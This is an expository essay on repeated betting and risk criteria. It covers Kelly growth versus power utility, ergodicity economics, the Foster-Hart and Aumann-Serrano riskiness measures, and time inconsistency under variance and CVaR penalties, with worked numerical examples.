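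*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 trials starting from a wealth of 1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269, and 166 finished with more than 100,000. But 130 finished with no more than they started with, and the unluckiest had 18 left.

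### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Samuelson accepted that a Kelly bettor is almost certain to finish ahead after enough rounds. He objected that this does not make the Kelly rule best for everyone, or even nearly best, however long the series. His counterexample was power utility,

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where γ is relative risk aversion and logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. With γ = 2, utility is −1/w, and the person should minimize

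½ × 1/(1 + 2f) + ½ × 1/(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + 2f = √2 × (1 − f), so f = (√2 − 1)/(2 + √2) = 12.1%.

This share is the same for every level of wealth and every horizon. If one round multiplies wealth w by Y, utility becomes −1/(wY), so current wealth only multiplies the expected utility of every share by the same positive factor. Let m be the smallest possible average of 1/Y. The induction used for exponential utility then gives a value of −mᵏ/w with k rounds left, and the same share is best in each round. Power utility is exponential utility applied to the logarithm of wealth, because w^(1−γ) = exp(−(γ − 1) ln w). Hakobyan and Lototsky credit Bellman and Kalaba with showing that no other reasonable utility function makes a constant share optimal.

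The same argument applies when the person cannot choose the size of the stake. With the proportional bold and cautious lotteries, a person with power utility should choose bold every time if γ is below about 1.24, and cautious every time if γ is above that. Someone with γ = 2 should choose the cautious lottery in every one of a thousand rounds, even though the bold one makes wealth grow faster.

A person with γ = 2 should consider the Kelly stake exactly as good as not betting, whatever the horizon, because it leaves the average of 1/wealth unchanged. To them, staking 12.1% is worth a sure gain of 2.9% per round, which would multiply wealth by 18 over 100 rounds. Yet if a Kelly bettor and someone staking 12.1% bet on the same tosses, the Kelly bettor has an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and a 99.7% chance after 1,000.

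These facts are compatible because the person cares so much about avoiding very low wealth. More than half of the Kelly bettor's average disutility after 100 rounds comes from series with 33 wins or fewer, which leave the bettor with less than 0.3% of their starting wealth. These are the same rare series in which a hundred of Samuelson's bets lose money overall. Samuelson also conceded in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) that the Kelly bettor will beat someone who follows their own taste for risk "with odds that go to one as N soars", but this gives the other person no reason to change their stake.

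People with γ below 1 should stake more than the Kelly share. With square-root utility (γ = ½), the best stake is 50% of wealth, at which typical growth is zero. Someone with this utility accepts median wealth that never rises in return for a small chance of enormous wealth.

Whether a constant share is optimal depends on the utility function. Samuelson also considered functions with an upper limit and a finite value at zero wealth. No constant share is optimal for these functions, and the best policy usually takes more risk than Kelly at low wealth and less at high wealth, much like the best policy for someone aiming at a target.

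An article published by the Society of Actuaries (2014) adds that Samuelson's argument applies only when all final wealth comes from the investments. Other income changes how much to stake. Suppose someone with γ = 2 has 100 to bet with and will receive another 100 after the last round. In a series of up to five rounds, they should stake 12.1% of the combined sum, which is 24% of their money at the start. Someone who must keep 50 to repay a debt should stake 12.1% of the other 50.

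### Replies to Samuelson

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but argues that the Kelly rule is still useful in many applications. According to Ziemba, nobody in the debate had claimed that the rule maximizes utility functions other than the logarithm. This argument supports the rule as a way to make money grow, but gives no reason for someone with other preferences to follow it.

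Ziemba also quotes Harry Markowitz, who considered it reasonable to say that one portfolio does better than another "in the long run" if it is certain to overtake the other and stay ahead forever. Markowitz added that this does not necessarily make it the right choice for an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon. David Luenberger studied investors who care only about what happens to their wealth in the limit, as the number of rounds grows without bound. Under his assumptions, such investors should judge portfolios by the mean of log growth, or by its mean and variance. This gives the growth rate a foundation outside expected utility, but only for preferences over endless sequences.

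*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the Kelly rule can be almost sure to win after a moderate number of rounds when risk is low, but can take very long to reach that point in risky business ventures and undiversified speculation.

### The ergodicity argument

The physicist Ole Peters rejects the terms of this debate. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average across many people at one moment. Wealth that grows by multiplication is not ergodic. In a standard example from Fight Finance's course notes, a coin toss turns each dollar into $1.50 or $0.60. The average wealth across many players rises by 5% per toss, but one player who keeps reinvesting everything typically loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, players who started with $1 have an average of $131, but the median player has half a cent.

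Peters (2019) argues in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists pay attention to this difference. He proposes that people should maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time. When payoffs multiply wealth, this is the Kelly rule. Price and Connaughton (2023) explain in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* that when payoffs add to wealth, maximizing growth means choosing the lottery with the highest mean. In that case, a person should always choose the original bold lottery over the original cautious one, but for a different reason than in the proportional version.

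On this view, the way wealth grows determines the right choice, so people do not need a utility function to express their taste for risk. In an earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters complains that an arbitrary choice of utility function can justify reckless behavior. Square-root utility is a good example, since maximizing it means staking half of one's wealth for no typical growth.

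But under expected utility theory, people should maximize average utility, not average wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse to reinvest everything in the coin toss that turns each dollar into $1.50 or $0.60, and even someone with square-root utility would narrowly refuse, so the example does not refute the theory.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor who continuously divides wealth between a safe asset and a stock fund. Growth maximization puts the share

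(μ − r) / σ²

in stocks, where μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the safe return and σ² is the variance of stock returns. Power utility divides this share by γ. The two theories agree when γ = 1, and neither recommendation depends on the horizon. Toda acknowledges that their disagreement at other values of γ will not persuade anyone who has already rejected expected utility.

Toda mainly criticizes Peters's approach for producing few testable predictions and for leaving it unclear what someone who earns a salary, spends money along the way and saves for retirement should do. The charge of pseudoscience seems too strong, since Toda's own comparison gives a testable prediction. The objection about salaries and spending is harder to answer, because the goal of maximizing the growth of wealth does not determine when to spend it.

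One experiment supports a prediction of Peters's theory. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that the same people chose as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when payoffs multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when payoffs were added to it. A single fixed utility function would not predict this change. Toda notes that Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticize the experiment in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. Price and Connaughton used simulated choices to show that risk preferences can be hard to infer in such research, because people with different preferences make the same choices once they are rich enough.

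Even perfect evidence about how people choose would not show that they should maximize growth. Price and Connaughton call the growth-maximizing policy "time-optimal" because it is certain to produce the most wealth in the infinite limit, which Samuelson had already conceded. Calling it that does not make the Kelly stake any better than refusing to bet for someone with γ = 2 and 100 rounds to play.

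### Reasons to stake less than Kelly

Many investors use fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly share. In the main example, staking half the Kelly share (12.5% of wealth) keeps 76% of the maximum growth rate, while staking double the Kelly share (50%) loses all of it. Someone unsure of the odds is therefore safer staking too little than too much. When the odds are known, this reason doesn't apply, and only the person's attitude to risk can justify staking less than the Kelly share.

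Half Kelly is very close to the 12.1% that is best for γ = 2. Ziemba explains that the match is exact for investments with lognormal returns and approximate for others. In Ziemba's simulation, switching from full to half Kelly raised the worst result from 18 to 145 and reduced the number of bettors who did not finish ahead from 130 to 46. But the median result fell from 17,269 to 8,043, and only one bettor finished above 100,000.

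Hakobyan and Lototsky derive fractional Kelly by subtracting a penalty for the variance of log growth from the growth rate. Every penalty above zero leads to a smaller stake than Kelly, and a person can reach any fraction by choosing the right penalty. For an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, the Kelly share is 50%. A penalty equal to the variance lowers it to about 20%, which cuts growth by about 38% and variance by about 86%. (Hakobyan and Lototsky put the loss of growth at about 30%, but their formulas give the higher figure.)

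A person might instead want to maximize the wealth that they can be reasonably sure of reaching. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, solves this problem exactly for someone who stakes the same share of their wealth in every round. Suppose they want to be at least 95% sure after 100 rounds of the main example. They find the largest number of wins that they have at least a 95% chance of reaching, which is 42. They then use the Kelly formula as if the chance of winning were 42/100, and stake 0.42 − 0.58/2 = 13%.

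| Required chance of reaching the amount | Wins counted on in 100 rounds | Best constant stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25% |
| 90% | 44 | 16% |
| 95% | 42 | 13% |
| 99% | 38 | 7% |

These stakes depend on the number of rounds, unlike the stake for power utility. For a 95% chance, the best stake rises from 13% over 100 rounds to 21% over 1,000. Long proves that the best stake approaches the Kelly share as the number of rounds grows.

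Over a few rounds, the stake that maximizes median wealth can differ from the Kelly stake. In Long's example, a bettor divides their wealth between two outcomes with chances of 60% and 40%, both paying the same odds. The Kelly rule puts 60% on the likelier outcome, but putting two thirds on it gives the highest median after three rounds. In the main example, the median after three rounds is not unique, because the chance of two or more wins is exactly one half. Staking 50% maximizes the upper end of the range of possible medians, and staking nothing maximizes the lower end.

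Keeping the share constant also limits what someone can achieve under this criterion. Over three rounds, someone who always stakes 50% has an even chance of finishing with at least twice their starting wealth. If they can vary the stake, they can have an even chance of multiplying it by 3.86. To do this, they stake 57% first, and then bet so that they finish with 3.86 times their starting wealth after two or more wins and with nothing otherwise. As in the target problem, the criterion counts only whether they reach an amount, so they have no reason to protect any wealth in the other cases.

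### Stakes near a boundary

The Kelly rule assumes the person can always keep betting. But a fund may have to close if it loses too much, and a borrower may have to sell everything at a bad price. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 100 and one round left, and that falling below 80 forces a sale that leaves them with 30. They should stake 20% instead of the Kelly stake of 25%, because losing 25% would leave them with 75 and trigger the sale.

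Zhang and colleagues study this problem over many rounds. The person chooses one share at the start and keeps it. If wealth falls to a threshold, play ends and they keep a smaller residual sum. When wealth moves continuously, the best share is always below Kelly if the person could reach the threshold before the last round. It is lowest near the threshold and approaches Kelly far above it. An observer who did not know about the threshold would think the person was unusually risk-averse, even though the person was maximizing the average logarithm of final wealth.

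As the horizon lengthens, the best share can first fall and then rise. More rounds make the person more likely to hit the threshold, but the forced sale can happen only once, while growth continues for as long as they avoid it. In the long run, the best share approaches a level that does not depend on how much the sale would leave them.

With separate rounds, a threshold can also encourage risk. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person whose wealth falls below a threshold of 100 keeps a residual of 90% of the threshold. A single loss that would take wealth from 105 to about 82 therefore leaves the person with 90, and someone else bears the rest of the loss. Staking more than Kelly can then be best, but only if a loss can take wealth far enough below the threshold that the residual is more than the person would otherwise have left.

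### The wealth needed to accept an indivisible gamble

A person who must take a gamble whole can avoid staking too much only by refusing it. Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, identify the wealth below which a gamble becomes too risky. For a gamble g that has a positive mean and can lose money, this critical wealth R solves

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0.

For the original bold lottery, the condition is (1 + 4/R)(1 − 2/R) = 1, so R = 4. A person with a wealth of 4 stakes half of it on the main example's bet, the fraction at which growth is zero. For Samuelson's bet, R is 200, the wealth at which someone with logarithmic utility starts to accept it. The cautious lottery never loses money, so it has no critical wealth. A person with more than 4 therefore can't use Foster and Hart's rule to choose between the two lotteries.

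Foster and Hart's guarantee covers an endless series of gambles, which may differ in size. The person cannot borrow, and may accept or refuse each gamble. Bankruptcy here means that wealth shrinks towards zero. If the person refuses every gamble whose R is above their current wealth, no gamble they accept lowers their expected log wealth, and this prevents bankruptcy with probability 1.

A lower cutoff can lead to ruin. Suppose a person accepts the bold lottery at a wealth of 3, and accepts larger or smaller versions in proportion to their wealth. If others keep offering the largest version this person will accept, each win multiplies the person's wealth by 7/3 and each loss multiplies it by 1/3. One win and one loss leave them with 7/9 of what they had, and in the long run their wealth goes to zero.

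If the bold lottery always has the same size, however, a much weaker rule is enough. Someone who starts with a whole-number amount of wealth and refuses the bold lottery whenever they have 2 or less can never reach zero. R protects people from gambles that shrink along with their wealth, and the original problem has no such gambles because its set of lotteries is fixed.

*Cryptocurrency portfolio optimization with multivariate normal tempered stable processes and Foster-Hart risk* (2020) describes R as the minimum reserve a person should have at the start. This is misleading because the rule works only if they recheck their wealth before every gamble. Someone who starts with 4 and accepts the bold lottery every time has a 38% chance of eventually losing everything. This risk also counts against always choosing the lottery with the highest mean when payoffs add to wealth, since that advice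 doesn't account for running out of money.

Foster and Hart (2013) derive the same number as the minimal wealth requirement that satisfies four basic axioms. *A Dynamic Extension of the Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness* (2014) shows that the measure still prevents long-run bankruptcy when information arrives over time. However, the measure is not time-consistent, so one risk can be certain to rank above another tomorrow without ranking above it today.

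### A different index of riskiness

Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed another index in 2008. Their R solves

E[exp(−g/R)] = 1.

For the bold lottery, exp(2/R) is again the golden ratio, so the index R is about 4.16. Its reciprocal, 0.24, is the absolute risk aversion at which a person with exponential utility is indifferent between accepting the lottery and refusing it. The higher the index, the less risk-averse such a person must be to accept.

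The two numbers for the bold lottery are close but mean different things. Foster and Hart's 4 is a level of wealth, while Aumann and Serrano's 4.16, in the same units, measures how quickly extra wealth reduces the danger of repeating a fixed gamble. If a person starts with an even amount w and accepts the bold lottery forever, their chance of ever running out is exp(−w/4.16), which is 38% from a wealth of 4 and 0.8% from 20. For other gambles, the same formula with the gamble's own Aumann–Serrano number gives an upper limit on the chance.

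The indexes can differ widely when a large loss is unlikely. A gamble that loses 100 once in a thousand times and otherwise wins 1 has an Aumann-Serrano index of about 28 and a Foster-Hart index slightly above 100. The Foster-Hart index must be higher than the largest possible loss, because someone with less wealth could not cover that loss. The index is therefore very sensitive to the worst case, even when that case is very unlikely.

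### Why avoiding bankruptcy is not enough

The guarantee against bankruptcy gives little protection over any finite number of rounds. Suppose a person repeatedly accepts gambles exactly at their critical wealth, so that each one doubles or halves what they have. Their wealth does not converge to zero, so they satisfy Foster and Hart's criterion. But after ten rounds they have a 17% chance of holding less than a tenth of their starting wealth, and if they play forever, their wealth will at some point fall below any positive amount.

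Someone playing only one round might also reasonably use a different cutoff. With power utility and γ = 2, they should refuse the bold lottery until their wealth exceeds 8, because below that it is worse than keeping what they have. With square-root utility, they should accept it at a wealth of 3, even though this is below the critical wealth, because they will finish with either 7 or 1 and face no later gambles that could bankrupt them.

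## Penalizing variance or bad tails: plans that are later abandoned

A person who wants a high, predictable total can choose the plan with the highest mean total minus a penalty for variance. Investors have used this criterion since Harry Markowitz proposed it in 1952. It is easy to apply to a single round, but over several rounds, the plan that is best by this criterion at the start may no longer be best by it halfway through.

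### The best plan for two rounds

Let S be the total payoff from two rounds with the example lotteries, and let the person score each policy by

E[S] − 0.05 Var[S].

There are eight policies, and each leads to four equally likely totals. In the table, a "good" first payoff is 4 from the bold lottery or 1 from the cautious one.

| First round | After a good payoff | After a bad payoff | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
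|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bold | bold | bold | 8, 2, 2, −4 | 2 | 18 | 1.100 |
| bold | cautious | bold | 5, 4, 2, −4 | 1.75 | 12.19 | **1.141** |
| bold | bold | cautious | 8, 2, −1, −2 | 1.75 | 15.19 | 0.991 |
| bold | cautious | cautious | 5, 4, −1, −2 | 1.5 | 9.25 | 1.038 |
| cautious | bold | bold | 5, −1, 4, −2 | 1.5 | 9.25 | 1.038 |
| cautious | bold | cautious | 5, −1, 1, 0 | 1.25 | 5.19 | 0.991 |
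| cautious | cautious | bold | 2, 1, 4, −2 | 1.25 | 4.69 | 1.016 |
| cautious | cautious | cautious | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.975 |

The best plan is to start with a risky lottery, switch to a safer one after a win, and stay with the risky one after a loss. If a person with logarithmic utility switches, they take more risk after a win or less after a loss.

Now suppose the person wins the first round, so they have 4 for certain and one round left. By the same criterion, the bold lottery adds 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.55 and the cautious one adds 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.4875. The person therefore wants to play bold, although they had planned to play cautious. They have learned nothing unexpected, and the penalty is still 0.05. Samuelson's colleague faced the same time inconsistency under Buchak's theory, where the best plan at the start did not stay best.

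### Where the inconsistency comes from

The variance of the total is the sum of two parts. One is the variance that remains after the first payoff, averaged over the possible first payoffs. The other is the variance of the expected total given the first payoff, since a win raises that expectation and a loss lowers it.

If the person always plays bold, they expect a total of 5 after a win and −1 after a loss. Each is 3 away from their average, so together they contribute 9 to the variance. The last round contributes another 9. Under the best plan, the person expects 4.5 after a win and −1 after a loss, which contributes 7.56, and the last round contributes 4.63 on average.

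Turning cautious after a win lowers the mean by 0.25. It also lowers the penalty by 0.219 because the last round varies less, and by 0.072 because the expected totals after a win and a loss are closer together. The total reduction in the penalty, 0.291, exceeds the loss in the mean, so the plan is worthwhile at the start. Once the person has won, the expected total after a loss no longer counts, and the reduction of 0.072 disappears. The remaining 0.219 is less than 0.25, so the bold lottery looks better.

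Chen and colleagues penalize deviations from conditional means but not variation in the means themselves, including its interaction with earlier luck. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the best plan under their criterion is to choose the bold lottery in both rounds, whether the plan is evaluated at the start or later.

### Searching over a trial mean

Backward induction cannot maximize this score directly, because the penalty depends on the average total. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, get around this with a simple fact about variance. The average squared distance from a number y is smallest when y is the mean, and it then equals the variance. The best score is therefore the largest value of

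E[S − 0.05(S − y)²]

over all policies and all trial means y. For a fixed y, this is an ordinary expected-utility problem with a quadratic utility function, so backward induction solves it.

In the last round of the example, the bold lottery is better when the running total is below y + 0.5. Suppose the person starts with a policy of always playing bold, which has a mean of 2. With y = 2, they should switch to the cautious lottery at totals above 2.5. Working backwards, they get the plan shown in bold type in the table, which has a mean of 1.75. With y = 1.75, the threshold falls to 2.25 but the plan stays the same, so the search stops.

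Quadratic utility also explains why the person becomes cautious after winning. The function's slope falls as the total rises, while its curvature stays constant, so absolute risk aversion rises with the total.

Xia and Yu prove that this alternation between plans and trial means always stops, but it can stop at a plan that isn't the best. In a single round with a penalty of 0.058, the bold lottery scores 0.478 and the cautious one 0.4855. If the search starts with bold, the trial mean is y = 1. Bold is still worth 0.478 there, but cautious is worth only 0.471 because its mean is 0.5 away from y. The search therefore ends at bold, although cautious is better. In Xia and Yu's experiments, the method found the best plan for a portfolio and for a queue, but only a local optimum for managing an inventory. For a small problem, it is safer to try trial means across the whole possible range.

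### When winning more counts against a plan

Penalizing variance treats surprisingly good results as risk, as in the headline example. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that after unexpectedly large gains, someone may try to lose money to keep the variance small.

For example, an even chance of 40 or nothing has a mean of 20 and a variance of 400, so with a penalty of 0.05 per unit of variance it scores 20 − 20 = 0. If the person plans to throw away half of any winnings, they face an even chance of 20 or nothing, which scores 10 − 5 = 5. The criterion therefore favors throwing away half the winnings.

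One repair is to make the quadratic utility function flat after its peak. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe such a function in their account of the optimized certainty equivalent, a value defined as the highest of

y + E[u(S − y)]

over all numbers y. In the present example, u(t) is t − 0.05t² up to t = 10, and 5 from there on. The original gamble is then worth 5, the same as the gamble with half the prize. The extra 20 has no value to the person, but they no longer gain by destroying it. When no total is more than 10 above the mean, as in the two-round example, the repair makes no difference.

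Over many rounds, the penalty can favor strange plans even when nobody can throw money away. Suppose a person plays 1,000 rounds, choosing bold when their running total is on or below a path that rises by 0.75 per round, and cautious when it is above. The total keeps returning to the path, as in the earlier example of steering an average payoff. The final total averages about 742, with a standard deviation of only about 15, so the plan scores roughly 730.

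Always playing bold has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 95. It scores only 550, although it has more than a 99% chance of finishing above 742. Few people would give up about 258 on average to make the total this predictable. A penalty that seems moderate for two rounds can therefore be far too strong for a thousand, because the total's variance grows with every round if you always play bold but stays bounded if you steer.

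### How hard the general problem is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis study decision processes in which the available choices can change over time. They show that it is NP-hard to determine whether any policy achieves a given mean without exceeding a given variance, which means that no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

The proof takes a well-known puzzle, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a decision process. With a chance of one half, the process ends immediately and pays 0. Otherwise, the person goes through the list and chooses whether to gain or lose each number. The variance can be zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. That is possible for 3, 5 and 8, since 3 + 5 = 8, but finding such a split can be extremely hard for a long list of large numbers.

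This construction offers different choices at each step, so it does not prove that repeated choice from one fixed set of lotteries is equally hard. The example lotteries are also much easier than the worst cases because their payoffs are small whole numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give methods whose running time depends on the size of the payoffs as well as the length of the problem. The methods track the running total in the table and find which combinations of the average total and average squared total are possible. For problems like the example, they can approximate the whole trade-off between mean and variance.

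Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that under a limit on variance, a person can sometimes do better by choosing a policy at random. This never helps under a penalty on the variance of the total, because mixing two policies gives at least the average of their variances.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. (Papers that measure losses reverse the sign.) Value at risk is only the cutoff for that fraction, so it does not change if the outcomes below the cutoff become much worse.

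At the 50% level, one round of the bold lottery is worth −2 and one round of the cautious lottery is worth 0. At the 80% level, the worst outcomes of the bold lottery are all of its losses and three fifths of its wins. The average is

(0.5 × −2 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.8 = 0.25.

The cautious lottery is worth 0.375 at this level. When α is 100%, the measure is simply the mean.

To maximize this measure, a person can use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. In terms of payoffs, the average of the worst share α is the highest value of

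η − E[max(0, η − S)] / α

over all numbers η. The second term is the average shortfall below η, divided by α. For a fixed η, the person has a utility function that rises in a straight line up to η and is flat above it, so η is the position of a kink. The best kink for a given policy is at the edge of the bad tail, which means that the method finds the value at risk at the same time.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott applied this idea to repeated decisions in 2011. The procedure has three steps:

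1. Fix a kink η.
2. Use backward induction to find the policy with the smallest average shortfall below η.
3. Repeat for other kinks and choose the one with the highest value.

One table can cover all kinks, because the choice in each round depends only on the number of rounds left and how far the running total is below the kink. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that one extra variable is enough even when the person discounts later payoffs.

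### A two-round example with the worst 80%

Take α = 80% and set the kink at 5. In the last round, the average shortfalls below 5 are:

- **After a bold win, at 4:** 1.5 with the bold lottery and 0.5 with the cautious one.
- **After a bold loss, at −2:** 6 with bold and 6.5 with cautious.
- **After a cautious win, at 1:** 3 with bold and 3.5 with cautious.
- **After a cautious payoff of 0:** 4 with bold and 4.5 with cautious.

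Starting bold and then choosing the smaller shortfall gives an average shortfall of (0.5 + 6)/2 = 3.25, while starting cautious gives (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The person should therefore start bold, which has a value of 5 − 3.25/0.8 = 0.938.

Repeating the calculation for every possible total gives three local peaks:

| Kink | Best policy | Average shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | always cautious | 1 | 0.750 |
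| 5 | bold, then cautious after a win and bold after a loss | 3.25 | 0.938 |
| 8 | always bold | 6 | 0.500 |

The value falls to 0.5 at a kink of 3 and to 0.44 at a kink of 7, so a search that only moves uphill could stop at 2 or 8. The highest value is at 5, which is also the best plan under the variance penalty. That plan is best for α between 75% and about 92%. The always-cautious plan is best below that range, and the always-bold plan is best above it.

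This plan is also time inconsistent, but here the person abandons it after a loss. They had planned to play bold at that point because every total they could still reach is below 5, where the utility function is a straight line and only the average matters. But if they apply the 80% criterion afresh to the last round, they focus on the bad outcomes of that round alone and prefer cautious, at 0.375, to bold, at 0.25.

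*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends the method to a broad class of criteria. Its tables store the whole distribution of future payoffs for each running total (the "stock"). For conditional value at risk, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues show that a fine enough grid of kinks gets as close to the best value as desired, because moving the kink slightly changes the value only slightly.

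They also adapt the method to maximize the average of the best outcomes. This suits a search for new algorithms, where a person can keep the best results and discard the failures. In another test, they trained a single system to finish Pong games with different target scores, which they set by changing its starting stock.

### Keeping to the plan

A person can avoid time inconsistency by committing to a plan at the start, for example by giving a program or another person instructions that can't be changed later. This preserves the full value of the best plan. In the variance example, a person who knows that they would otherwise always play bold would pay up to 0.041 for this commitment. After a win, the same person would pay up to 0.0625 to get out of it. If they can buy both the commitment and the release, they may pay twice and still end up always playing bold.

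Whether the commitment is reasonable depends on why the person dislikes variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a manufacturer that deposits material on components and wants them to be similar. After the first round, some components have more material than average and others have less. The manufacturer should still care about this gap because all the components exist at the same time. A gambler who has won the first round has less reason to care about the gap between his result and the result after a loss, because the loss did not happen.

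Xia and Yu describe a related proposal by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, in which the state is the distribution of the positions the person could be in, as if a whole population were playing. This makes the problem time consistent, but there are too many possible distributions to solve it in practice.

### Planning against one's later selves

A person who cannot commit to a plan can predict their later choices and plan around them, as the sophisticated chooser did under Buchak's theory. With a variance penalty of 0.05, the person knows that they will play bold in the last round whatever happens. Starting bold then scores 1.10, while starting cautious scores 1.0375. They therefore play bold twice and score 0.041 less than the best plan.

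For known, independent lotteries, this approach always leads to specializing, apart from ties. Money already won does not affect the last choice, because adding a fixed sum to every total raises both scores equally. The last payoff is therefore independent of the earlier ones, and its variance adds to theirs. The previous choice then also depends only on each lottery's mean minus the penalty times its variance, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Chen and colleagues' variance penalty gives the same rule, with the same border of 0.057.

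This policy is simple and the person will actually follow it, but it can score much lower by the original criterion. With three rounds and a penalty of 0.05, the best plan scores 1.725 and always playing bold scores 1.65. With 1,000 rounds, always playing bold scores 180 less than the steering plan. This gap should not worry someone who thinks the criterion overvalues steering.

In the 80% example, a person who takes their later choices into account expects to choose cautiously in the last round, so they also choose cautiously at the start. The value of this plan is 0.75, compared with 0.938 for the best plan.

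### Applying the measure round by round

The third remedy changes the criterion. With a nested risk measure, the person values the last round first and treats that value as a sure payment. They then apply the same measure to the previous round, and continue back to the start. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, write this condition as

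Rₜ(X) = Rₜ(Rₜ₊₁(X)),

where Rₜ(X) is the value that the person gives to a final payoff X at time t. Because today's value depends on the future only through tomorrow's value, the person has no reason to abandon the plan.

However, a nested measure can be extremely pessimistic, because good rounds cannot make up for bad ones. Suppose the person values a lottery by the average of the worst half of its outcomes. One round of the bold lottery is worth −2, so the nested value of ten rounds is −20, the worst possible total, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. Applied directly to the total, the same measure gives 2.62. For ten rounds of the cautious lottery, the nested value is 0 and the direct value is 3.77.

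The nested value also depends on when the person learns the result, even if the distribution of totals stays the same. Two cautious rounds pay a total of 0, 1 or 2 with chances of one quarter, one half and one quarter. A single draw with these payoffs and chances is worth 0.5 at the 50% level, but the two separate rounds have a nested value of 0.

Beiglböck and colleagues argue that timing can be a legitimate part of risk. It can matter to someone who must decide how much to spend before knowing the final result. But a person who cares only about the final total and makes no other decisions along the way has little reason to value that total differently because the news comes in two parts.

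### Why exponential criteria are special

A theorem that Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer published in 2009 explains why it is so hard to avoid these costs. Suppose a measure satisfies these conditions:

- A payoff that is at least as high in every case has at least as high a value.
- Adding a sure amount to a payoff raises its value by that amount.
- A chance of losing money, with no chance of a gain, is worse than nothing.
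- The measure is time consistent.
- Its value at the start depends only on the distribution of the final total.

Then it must be the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, for some level of risk aversion or risk seeking, or a limiting case, either the mean or the worst possible outcome. The original proof used an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two rounds are enough if new random events with any distribution can occur in each round.

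Every other criterion violates at least one condition. Nested conditional value at risk depends on when the person learns the results. Ordinary conditional value at risk depends only on the total but is not time consistent. Logarithmic utility is time consistent, but adding a sure 1 can raise the certainty equivalent by more than 1 because the extra wealth makes the person less risk-averse.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. They ask which criteria backward induction can optimize in every decision process without tracking the money already won, and they prove that any such criterion must have two properties. Adding the same sum to two payoffs must not reverse their ranking (the translation property), and mixing each of them with the same third possibility must not reverse it either (the independence property).

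The variance penalty has the translation property but fails the independence property, as the two-round example shows. After a win, the bold lottery is better than the cautious one, scoring 0.55 against 0.4875. But if each is mixed 50-50 with the same results after a loss, the ranking reverses, and the mixture with the bold lottery scores 1.100 against 1.141 for the mixture with the cautious one.

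Logarithmic utility has the independence property but not the translation property, because which lottery is better depends on wealth. The only continuous criteria with the independence property are those that rank policies by expected utility. Of these, only the ones with linear or exponential utility functions also have the translation property, by an argument like Harvey's.

A person can still optimize other criteria despite this result. The translation property is unnecessary once the table includes the running total, as it did for logarithmic utility. But Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their method still requires a form of independence. Variance and conditional value at risk lack it, so the person must also search over trial values of the mean or the kink, respectively. The search finds the best plan at the start but gives the person no reason to keep following it once another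 plan is better by the same criterion.

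## Judging the spread of single payoffs: one lottery or a random mixture

A hospital that treats a thousand patients faces the same choice a thousand times, but each patient gets only one result. Suppose one drug is worth 10 to a patient 97% of the time and −100 otherwise, while another is always worth 3. The first drug's total value averages 6,700 with a standard deviation of about 590, so it is almost certain to exceed the second drug's 3,000. But the first drug badly harms about 30 patients, and the other patients' gains don't compensate them.

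The hospital may therefore want to judge a policy by the distribution of the single payoffs instead of their total. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, study criteria of this kind and also motivate them with drug trials. Such a criterion depends only on the share of a run's payoffs at each level. For example, the average of the worst 5% of payoffs is −56 for the first drug and 3 for the second.

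### Spread within a run and uncertainty about the total

*Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) applies the mean-variance criterion to the payoffs a player collects in a run, so the variance measures how far those payoffs differ from their average. This variance can be large when the total is nearly certain, and zero when the total is very uncertain.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin once to decide whether to take a sure 2 or a sure 0 in every round. Their payoffs have no spread within the run, but their total after 100 rounds is equally likely to be 200 or 0.

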